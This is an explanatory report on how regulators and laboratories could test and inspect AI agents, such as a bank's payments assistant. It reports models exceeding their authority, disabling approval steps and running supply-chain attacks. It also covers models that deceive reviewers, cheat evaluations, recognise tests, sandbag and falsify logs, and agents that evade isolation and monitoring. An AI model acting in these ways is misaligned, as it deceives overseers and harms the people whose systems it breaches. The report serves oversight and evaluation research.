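The laboratory could reduce this problem by replaying real work. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, and had Astra redo the last turn of each while another model simulated the tools. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 tasks, or 0.063 per cent, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, an employee had asked for an hourly helper that would fix failing tests and merge code when certain conditions were met. Astra gave the helper every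 available permission and, without being asked, turned off the approval step for individual actions. A laboratory that tested only whether Astra itself followed approval rules could easily have missed this.

Replaying tasks still falls short of testing a system in use. The simulation covered only the last turn, and software engineers at an AI company ask for different things than a bank's customers do. OpenAI treats the result mainly as a signal about risk inside the company.

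### Measuring whether a system pursues goals

If researchers could measure goal pursuit directly, a laboratory might not have to infer it from rare violations. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) proposed a measure in which, roughly, a system is directed at a goal to the extent that assuming it has that goal helps an observer predict its behaviour.

The examiner writes down a candidate goal as a utility function, which gives every outcome a score. For each average score that a system could achieve, the examiner works out the most random behaviour that would achieve it. This produces a range of models, from very poor to perfect pursuit of the goal, so a system that pursues the goal badly can still count as goal-directed. The examiner then finds the model that best predicts the system's behaviour. The system's "maximum entropy goal-directedness" is how much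 better that model predicts its behaviour than random guessing does.

Suppose the payments assistant repeatedly chooses between two payment routes, and one of them earns the bank a fee. If the assistant picks that route 90 per cent of the time, the best model also picks it with a probability of 0.9. Measured in bits, its advantage over a coin toss is:

1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.53

An assistant that always chose the fee would score 1, and one that chose at random would score 0.

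This measure requires the examiner to guess the goal. An assistant that ignores fees but systematically favours one supplier would score 0 if the examiner tested only for fees. Examiners can test for a long list of goals, but low scores on all of them would not rule out a goal missing from the list. A high score is also poor evidence of planning, because a one-line program that always selects the fee-earning route would score 1 even though it could not pursue the fee if somebody blocked that route.

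*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) separates goal-directedness from ability by defining it as a model's willingness to use its capabilities towards a goal. An examiner therefore has to compare the model's performance on a complex task with what its abilities would allow. Suppose an assistant finds the right invoice in 90 per cent of cases and reads the amount correctly in 90 per cent when it does each job separately. If the two are independent, it should manage both about 81 per cent of the time. If it manages only 54 per cent, it is achieving two-thirds of what its abilities would allow.

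Everitt and colleagues ran four main tasks on models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and found that most were not fully goal-directed. Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the finding may not hold for current ones. The method also measures only whether a model pursues the goal an examiner has assigned. An assistant that neglected its assigned work to pursue another goal would get a low score, so the test could wrongly certify it as a non-agent.

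Later work also examines the inside of the model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that an agent may pursue a goal and still fail consistently because it lacks the ability. The researchers therefore tested the agent's capabilities before altering its environment. Changes that kept the difficulty the same did not disrupt the agent's behaviour, but harder tasks and irrelevant cues that looked like goals did. The researchers then looked for signs that the agent had represented its goal, using probes, simple programs that try to read information from a model's internal activity. Probing requires access to that activity, so a laboratory with only black-box access could not do it.

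A low score can therefore mean several things. Suppose the laboratory leaves a security hole through which the payments assistant could take over the database of confirmed payments, and the assistant never uses it. The assistant may be unable to exploit the hole, it may be able to but put little effort into the task, or it may have no goal that the database would serve. The laboratory can check for inability by giving the assistant better tools, more time or a hint about the hole, and for lack of effort by offering it a strong reason to succeed. If the assistant still does not take over the database, the absence of such a goal becomes more likely. But the assistant could also be hiding what it can do, which is known as sandbagging. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, quotes OpenAI as saying of this possibility in Astra that "we would likely be unable to catch it".

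### What tests have caught

Tests are much better at finding systems that exceed their authority. On 28 September 2026, AISI published results from its pre-release tests of a version of Astra. AISI gave Astra a difficult hacking problem, told it that earlier attempts had failed, and made it look as if somebody had left internet access on by accident. Other AI models simulated every tool's responses, so Astra could not reach any real system. AISI had also switched off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks.

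GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that the target relies on, and here that software was outside the scope of the exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol completed such an attack in 6.3 per cent of runs. GPT-5.5 never did, but AISI gave it a smaller set of tests, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. To get its code accepted, Astra invented identities, deceived the simulated developers and posted comments disputing accurate security reviews.

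Astra often asked for permission before it attacked. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The other two models never asked. A real approval gate would have held the action until a person answered.

Clearer instructions greatly reduced the number of attacks. In the results AISI gave OpenAI for the system card, Astra attacked targets on the internet in 60 of 499 samples (12 per cent) when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 12 per cent rate is well below the 29.2 per cent that AISI published later, perhaps because AISI changed the test or the way it counted. Two failures in 500 trials still leave an upper bound of about 1.3 per cent on the true failure rate, which would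 be far too high for a bank.

OpenAI's own test of the same tendency gave the opposite ranking. OpenAI set models very hard hacking problems and planted a vulnerable service, outside the assigned task, from which they could steal the answer. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted service in 55.4 per cent of runs, and Astra in none. If this had been the official test, Astra would have passed and GPT-5.6 Sol would have failed badly, even though Astra went out of bounds more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's test. OpenAI later cautioned in the system card that zero observed attacks do not establish that Astra would respect every limit on its authority.

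Astra's behaviour also varied with the kind of barrier it met. In one test, a second model had just rejected an action as unsafe, and Astra never tried to get round the rejection. In another, Astra met an access error or a content restriction in the software it was using, and it looked for a way round the barrier in 19 per cent of runs. OpenAI built both tests after Astra's training had finished.

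The closest test to the payments assistant placed models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transactions without a confirmation policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorised transactions with a confirmation policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |

The confirmation policy is a written instruction that tells the model when to ask for the user's approval, for example before a purchase. OpenAI made these tasks deliberately difficult, so ordinary use should produce fewer violations. But even with the policy, the model made unauthorised transactions in more than one task in 25, so no laboratory could certify that it always waits for approval.

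A developer can act on results like these before releasing a model. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* connects the decision to the kind of behaviour AISI had found. OpenAI could decide against releasing the model without knowing why it exceeded its authority or whether it had goals of its own.

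### Models that recognise a test

A clean result is less convincing if the model detected the test. Developers look for signs of this in the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers or acts. In the replayed Codex tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs of detecting a possible evaluation in 9.6 per cent of cases, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the original conversations, which came from a mixture of models, the rate was 0.76 per cent. Apollo found much higher rates in its own tests: 41.1 per cent for Astra at the second-highest reasoning setting, 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 at the same setting, and 50.6 per cent for Astra at the highest. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

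If the payments assistant recognises half the trials and always behaves well in those, only 1,500 of the laboratory's 3,000 trials are informative, and the 3/*n* bound doubles to 0.2 per cent, or 20 unauthorised payments a day. If it recognises every trial, the test gives no bound, and running more trials doesn't help.

No laboratory can measure this share exactly, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Models also differ in how well they can control what they write. When researchers instructed Astra to modify its reasoning in particular ways, it complied in 60.9 per cent of cases for reasoning of medium length, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5, according to Financial Express. So the rates for Astra could be too low and may be harder to compare with those of earlier models.

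The problem appears to be getting worse. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of recognising them. The same score is weaker evidence of good behaviour when the model recognises more of the tests. Mowshowitz infers that future versions will always recognise a test unless OpenAI changes course, but the passage he quotes gives no rates to support so strong a prediction.

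More realistic tests would help, and developers have made some progress. OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol pairs containing a real and a simulated version of a Codex session and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 42.6 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

A bad test result is also weaker evidence if the system recognised the test. Astra often considered whether AISI's exercises were simulations, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in them. If it attacked only because it had worked out that the targets were fake, it might leave real ones alone. AISI regards this as the main limitation of its study. But the system card mentions earlier incidents in which other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated and then acted outside their permitted limits. A system that attacks whatever it believes to be fake is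 safe only if it never mistakes a real target for a fake one.

The exercises with live internet access offer some evidence about real targets. Most of the unsanctioned actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and in one case an agent submitted a malicious change to a software project while a second agent pretended to have reviewed it. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found the attacks unsurprising because AISI had provided the internet access and disabled the classifiers. His point matters to how often customers would see such attacks, since they normally get the model with its safeguards on, but it matters less to what the model would do without them.

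### Models that cheat

Some models break the rules of the test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as an out-of-scope or rule-breaking action that serves as a shortcut to the goal. Every model AISI examined sometimes attempted to cheat in hacking exercises. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives rates of 12.6 per cent of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. AISI did not find that more capable models cheated more, and it suspects that the details of training matter more than ability.

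In one exercise, a configuration error made the problem impossible to solve. The model tried to get into AISI's testing infrastructure by writing a program and running it on an outside internet service. The attempt set off a security alert, and AISI says it could have succeeded against a less secure system.

AISI found these attempts by having another AI model read the records of each run, and treats its rates as minimums because that monitor can miss cases. When asked, the models did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their chains of thought often contained no reasoning about the cheating. A laboratory that relied on a system's own account of its behaviour would therefore wrongly certify some systems.

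Cheating also makes it hard to tell how capable a model is. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. AISI reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR's estimate depended on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated.

Suppose a model attempts 100 eight-hour tasks, solves 45 honestly, solves 20 by cheating and fails the other 35. If the examiner counts cheating as success, the model's success rate is 65 per cent. If the examiner counts it as failure, the rate is 45 per cent, and if the examiner excludes those runs, it is 56 per cent. Eight hours is within the model's time horizon under the first and third methods but beyond it under the second. A law that applied only above a certain time horizon would have to specify the method,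 or whether it covered a model could depend on which one the examiner chose.

The 20 cheating runs matter more than the other 80 for certifying that a model is bounded. Although a tester measuring the model's programming ability has a reason to discard those runs, one checking whether it stays within its authority should count each of them as a failure.

### Why failing a system is easier than passing it

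One well-documented violation is enough to refuse a certificate, whatever caused it. A result with no violations could mean that the system is bounded, but also that the tests left out the dangerous situation, the system recognised that it was being tested, the monitor missed a violation, or the system was not yet capable of a violation it would otherwise have attempted.

Testers often underestimate what a system can do. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to breach. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, and AISI stressed that such results show only a model's minimum capabilities. A certificate based on what a system seemed unable to do in tests could therefore be wrong from the start, or become wrong when a customer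 gave the system better tools.

Bayes' theorem shows how little a clean result can contribute. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a system would exceed its authority whenever it expected to get away with it. Suppose also that such a system would still pass the tests 95 per cent of the time because it recognises them, and that a harmless system always passes. After a clean result, the probability that the system is dangerous is:

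(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.19

The regulator has learned almost nothing. If a dangerous system would pass only 10 per cent of the time, the same result would leave a 2.4 per cent chance that the system is dangerous. The value of a pass therefore depends on how often the tests catch systems that should fail, which the regulator cannot learn from a list of passed tests.

A regulator could measure that rate by having engineers train some versions of the payments assistant to exceed their authority when they expect to go unnoticed, mix them with ordinary versions, and ask the laboratory to find them. AISI reports on its research blog that it ran a similar exercise, an "auditing game" that compared ten methods for detecting sandbagging. A laboratory that misses the planted versions should not certify anything. But a tendency that engineers plant may be easier to detect than one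 that arises by itself in training, so even a laboratory that finds every planted version might miss a natural case.

The bank could also collect much better evidence of how the assistant behaves in use by starting with the bounded version and having its clerks record every draft that exceeded the customer's authority. A month without such a draft would provide the 300,000 clean trials needed to support a standard of one in 100,000. These trials would resemble actual use because they would involve real customers' instructions, but the clerks would have to catch every violation. The assistant might still behave differently once it held a credential that released money, and a long-term planner would have a reason to stay within its authority until then.

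Independent laboratories should also write their own tests and keep them secret, since OpenAI's test and AISI's ranked the same two models in opposite orders. Even a large and varied set of tests would mainly give evidence of how often the system exceeds its authority in situations like those tested. To certify that a system is not disposed to pursue goals, an examiner would need independent evidence of how the developer trained the model and what happens inside it.

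## What regulators can observe about an AI system's architecture

An inspector who wants to know how an AI system works inside must gather information from several organizations. Suppose the law forbids any payment from leaving a bank without a clerk's decision, and the bank claims that its AI payments assistant complies. The company that trained the model holds the training records and the weights, which are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine the model's output. The bank holds the scaffold code, the credentials and the log of its clerks' approvals, and a cloud provider may own the computers.

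| Layer | Claim a firm might make | Access needed | Method | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model has no long-term goals | The weights and a way to run them | White-box audit | Nobody can yet read goals reliably from weights |
| Training data and method | We never trained it on tasks of more than 50 steps | Training records, data and saved copies of the model | Repeat parts of the training | Expensive, and small falsifications can escape |
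| Scaffold code | The program stops after ten turns | Source code and settings | Code review | The firm can change the settings afterwards |
| Permissions and network access | It has no payment credential and cannot reach the internet | Lists of credentials, network settings and the running system | Compare credentials with an inventory, and try to connect | Covers only the routes the inspector thinks of |
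| Approval records | A clerk approved every payment | The approval log and the payment network's own records | Match payments to approvals | Cannot show that the clerk read anything |
| Deployed version | Customers use the version you inspected | A reference copy, or hardware that can sign statements | Identity tests, attestation, zero-knowledge proofs | Identifies a version without judging it |

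### Reading the weights

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) made the first full case for letting auditors see more than inputs and outputs. White-box access gives an auditor the weights, the activations (the numbers a model computes while it runs) and the gradients, which show how a small change would alter the output. The paper also argues for "outside-the-box" access to the developer's code, data, documentation and internal test results.

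An auditor of the payments assistant could use gradients to search systematically for an instruction that triggers an unauthorised payment, whereas a black-box tester would have to guess. The auditor could also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to see whether it quickly shows an ability it had seemed to lack.

Developers have a reason to resist giving auditors more access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that, resources aside, stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. It recommends black-box access as the minimum, partly because the same audit then works on any architecture. It also claims that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, which is too strong because models now often recognise when they are being tested.

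Later work supports Casper and colleagues. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the programs that score AI answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. But the experiment tested a single planted goal, and the successful teams could look for traces of it in the data, so it doesn't show that anyone could find an unknown goal from the weights alone.

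Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can hide behaviour in some kinds of model so that no practical inspection of the finished model would find it.

### Checking how the developer trained the model

An inspector who cannot read a model's goals can still ask what training rewarded. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check the answer. The chips in a data centre would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights they were working on. The developer would keep a transcript of each training run, listing the data, the settings and copies of the model saved during training. An inspector would compare the fingerprints with the transcripts, and a fingerprint that matched no transcript would reveal an undeclared run.

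The inspector would also repeat some stretches of the training and see whether they produced the weights in the transcript. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) adds a check on the data. A model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on, so a saved copy should be better at predicting the documents that the transcript lists immediately before it. If the developer trained on something else and listed harmless documents instead, this effect would be missing.

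An inspector has to repeat more of the training run when the developer has falsified less of the transcript. Suppose the transcript has 1,000 stretches and 100 are false. An inspector who repeats 30 at random has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one false stretch. If only ten are false, the inspector has to repeat about 260 for a similar chance. For a training run that cost $100 million, that check would cost about $26 million.

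Exact repetition is also impossible in practice, because large groups of chips may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. The inspector therefore has to tolerate small discrepancies, and a dishonest developer could try to hide changes among them. Choi and colleagues ran their experiments on models far smaller than today's leading ones.

Reinforcement learning, which matters most for Cohen and colleagues' ban, is harder to inspect because the model generates much of its own training data by attempting tasks. The inspector would also need the simulated environments and the programs that awarded the rewards. Even a complete transcript might not reveal that a model was trained to imitate an older agent, because the inspector would see only a list of documents and would have to trace their origin.

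### Scaffolds, permissions and networks

Scaffold code is much easier to inspect because people write it to be read, or at least direct the AI systems that write it. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine the system that monitors its internal agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. They also found a possible way for Codex agents to bypass security restrictions and act with all of their users' permissions.

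An ordinary behavioural test might never have triggered either flaw. OpenAI told the researchers that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the fixes. Their findings applied only to the monitoring system as it stood up to 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it during the review. A regulator's findings about any code that changes every week would likewise apply only to the version it reviewed.

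To check permissions, an inspector needs a list of everything the system can do. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Leon Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a provider's basic task under EU law is to draw up such a list, covering the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects, and that this is more important than classifying the architecture. A typical finance agent might connect to accounting software, banking interfaces, a document store and email.

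The inspector of the payments assistant could ask the payment network which credentials can release the bank's money, then find out which person or program uses each one. Because this check doesn't depend on the bank's own list, the inspector should find any unlisted program that holds a credential, including the script from the earlier example that releases every draft in the queue.

For similar reasons, an inspector can check a claim that a system has no network access. The computer has a limited number of physical and virtual connections, and engineers know what each kind does. The inspector can examine them, try to reach an outside address from inside the system, and record any traffic that crosses the boundary, since a message that gets out would disprove the claim.

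The claim that a system has no goals is different, because nobody knows what an inspector would have to find. A goal has no known location in the weights, since each weight contributes to many unrelated computations. Probes can detect information that researchers already know how to label, such as the location an agent is trying to reach in a maze. But they need examples of what they detect, so like the behavioural measures, they can miss a goal that nobody thought to look for.

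### Developers who were wrong about their own systems

Even the easier claim needs an independent check, because developers make mistakes about their own networks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests built by one outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the open internet.

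Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test records and disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July. In August, while assembling records to share with METR, it discovered that the search had missed some tests that also had internet access. These included the fourth incident, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged, and no other case as serious turned up.

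Anthropic took seven months to learn that one of its models had broken into a real system, and it might have taken longer if METR had not needed the records. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that two of the organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the intrusion. OpenAI had a similar incident in a test by the security company Irregular, where an invented target happened to share its name with a real website. Irregular later traced the incidents its customers disclosed to a single faulty evaluation scenario.

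OpenAI made its larger mistake after it had already investigated a problem. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents gained unauthorized access to an internal system on 26 June. OpenAI paused a number of evaluations, dealt with the vulnerability and approved a restart on 7 July. By the next day, agents it had meant to isolate from one another were exchanging messages. About 1,200 of them eventually sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

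If an inspector had asked OpenAI on 7 July whether its agents were isolated, the company would probably have given an honest but wrong answer. A design mandate that relied on developers' statements would therefore miss some of the most dangerous failures. An inspector who tried to open an outside web page would have exposed Anthropic's misconfiguration in seconds. The OpenAI failure would have been harder to find, because an inspector would have had to test whether the agents could communicate with each other as well as with the outside world.

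### What METR's investigation could examine

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI first invited them to its offices for two days and then twice more, for six days in total. They received the messages the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and unedited chain of thought. They could also ask staff questions and run experiments, for which they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. METR accepted no other payment.

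This was enough to reconstruct how the agents had organised themselves and why many joined an attack they recognised as outside their task. But the scope excluded OpenAI's investigation process and planned remedies, earlier incidents in training, and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. One researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could have explained their behaviour, but Wijk and colleagues could not pursue this and saw very little of how OpenAI had trained the agents.

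According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to go further and ask whether investigators can trace misbehaviour to particular reinforcement learning runs, and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would deal with the cause. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign of redaction. But in about 7 per cent of them, agents had falsified parts of the record to show a different command from the one they had run. The cases found were small trials and easy to spot, though the investigators could not rule out that agents had altered other records without being detected.

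The three investigators also had far more material than they could read, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The agents doing the analysis made mistakes, such as leaving out a large amount of data when preparing a graph, and the investigators could not rule out that they had lied. Any regulator that inspects AI systems from their logs will face the same choice between reading a small sample carefully and trusting another AI system to read the rest.

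### Approval records

An approval log is good evidence only if the system whose actions it records cannot change it. The bank should therefore keep the log in a separate program that the assistant has no permission to alter. Each entry should contain the clerk's identity, the time, and the payee and amount that the clerk saw. An inspector can then get a list of payments from the payment network and check whether each one has a matching approval.

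At 10,000 instructions a day, the bank makes up to 3.65 million payments a year. A computer can match all of them to their approvals, so the inspector needn't rely on a sample. One payment without an approval, or with an approval for a different amount, is enough to prove a violation. A complete match proves only that a person or program used a clerk's login each time. The approval times can help, since no clerk can read and approve 500 payments in a minute, but whether people check what they approve is a separate problem.

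### Checking which version is running

Inspecting an AI system is of little use if the firm then runs a different one. SC Media suggests that every AI evaluation should leave a "receipt", like the record software teams keep of which version ran, with what configuration and who approved it. A receipt helps an honest firm find its mistakes, but a regulator that suspects dishonesty needs a method the firm cannot easily fake.

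*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents one such method. The inspector sends the same questions to a trusted copy of the model and to the public service, collects several answers from each, and measures how different the two sets are. The inspector then pools the answers, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a random split produces a difference at least as large. If this rarely happens, the service is probably running a different model.

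Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers measurably different from those produced by the weights Meta had released. Some providers compress models to make them cheaper to run, so a difference does not prove fraud. With about ten answers per question, the test detected the typical alteration only 77 per cent of the time. It also requires a trusted copy of the model, which developers of closed models would have to supply. A dishonest service could recognise the inspector's questions and send them to the approved version.

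Hardware attestation lets an inspector check which software a computer has loaded without relying on the model's answers. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the computer's chip. When the computer starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the loaded software and signs it with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The inspector compares this fingerprint with that of the approved version. If the bank changed the limit of ten turns to ten thousand, the fingerprints would no longer match, provided they covered the settings as well as the code.

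Supporting attestation reduces performance fairly little. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek et al., 2025) found that the protected mode that supports attestation on Nvidia's H100 chips reduced the amount of text a model could process in a given time by 4 to 8 per cent. On ordinary processors, the reduction was less than 10 per cent for Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters (individual weights).

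Attestation only identifies software, so someone still has to inspect the approved version. It also covers only the computers that provide it, and a bank could run an autonomous copy of the assistant on another machine. The firm under inspection may also own the chip and be able to tamper with it. In October 2025 the TEE.fail attack showed that someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors and forge attestations. A regulator that relied on attestation would therefore also need guards, seals or surprise visits to the data centre.

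A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trust in the chip. The developer first publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them. It then attaches a proof to an answer, showing that the answer came from running those weights on that input. Anyone can check the proof quickly without seeing the weights.

Producing the proof takes the most computing time. *zkGPT* (Qu et al., 2025) reports proofs in under 25 seconds for GPT-2, a 2019 model whose smallest version has roughly 120 million parameters. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports times of up to 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters. Even if one proof per payment instruction were enough, at 15 minutes each the bank's 10,000 daily instructions would take 2,500 hours of computing, or about 104 machines running all day. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, a proof for Llama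 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, would take nearly eight hours. A firm could instead prove a random sample of its answers, provided it could not predict which ones the regulator would choose.

Neither technique shows what happens to a model's answer afterwards. Even a perfect proof that the approved model drafted a payment would not show whether a clerk approved it before a script released the money.

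### Who has the legal power to look

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and other information from a model's developer. If these are not enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself and request technical access, including to the source code. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* adds that the office can order corrections and, in serious cases, restrict a model's availability in the EU. Mondaq also reports that a developer that ignores a request, answers misleadingly or obstructs an evaluation risks a fine under Article 101 of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

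The office can also inspect premises and interview people about the AI systems it supervises directly. These include systems whose provider also built the underlying model, so the office could visit a developer that sells an agent built on its own model. If the bank built its payments assistant on another company's model, a national authority would normally supervise the assistant while the AI Office supervised the model. The two regulators would have to cooperate to trace a payment from the model's weights to the payment network.

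So far, the office is known to have used these powers only to request information. Mondaq dates the first requests to 29 August, while *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Andreas Mätzler, gives 24 August. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, so he may have seen the letters himself. Some of the requests concerned safety, security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training content. The office will learn from the answers what developers believe about their systems, but its power to evaluate models may be more useful for finding out where those beliefs are wrong.

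American regulators have no such general power. MeriTalk reports that President Trump's order of 2 June set up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other partners. The American AI Security Act would make review compulsory and would also entitle the National Security Agency to information about a model's training, safety tests and planned deployment, which could reveal a good deal about its architecture.

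### Embedded evaluators

Outside researchers may see more than a government inspector if a company lets them work inside it. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026 defined an embedded evaluation as one in which independent evaluators get "employee-like access" to a developer's models, systems, staff and documents for an extended period. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to such evaluators in September, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

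Anthropic has largely put its promise into practice. Six METR researchers now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a UA.News article relaying a TechCrunch report. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues. Until recently METR worked on much weaker terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's own internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication.

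Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's publications, but it may ask METR to remove certain information, including details of a model's architecture. METR could therefore discover that a system's design broke the law and be unable to publish the details that prove it. METR could still tell the public that Anthropic had requested a removal and say whether it thought the request was justified. A regulator would need a right to see the full report.

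Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, attracted more criticism. Anthropic pays Accenture directly and has run a joint business group with it since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

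OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November it announced agreements with four organisations, whose terms Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, using saved copies of the model, records of its attempts at tasks and monitoring records.
- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. Among other things, they will assess whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.
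- Transluce, a research laboratory that evaluates AI models, will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will monitor training runs and help OpenAI correct unwanted behaviour.

METR's task covers the layer it could not examine after the Hugging Face attack, but critics say the programme falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

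Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) An employee who knew that a supposedly isolated system had an outside connection might therefore have trouble telling its assessors. Mowshowitz observes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

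OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The Commission may help to develop standards. In January 2027 its AI Office will hold a workshop on how long embedded evaluators should stay, what they should see and on what grounds a company may redact their reports. Until a government settles these questions in law, each developer can decide how much of its architecture outsiders see.

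### What would settle whether inspection works

The methods for checking training records and proving which model produced an answer have mostly been demonstrated on small models. The reviews at OpenAI each covered only part of a leading system. A regulator could run a trial to find out whether inspectors can verify a whole frontier system.

As in the exercise for testing laboratories, engineers would plant violations in some versions of a current system and leave others unchanged. They might add a month of unrecorded reinforcement learning, leave a credential out of the inventory, generate approvals with a script, or run a different model from the one on file. Inspectors would then have to identify which versions broke the rules, using only the access the law would give them.

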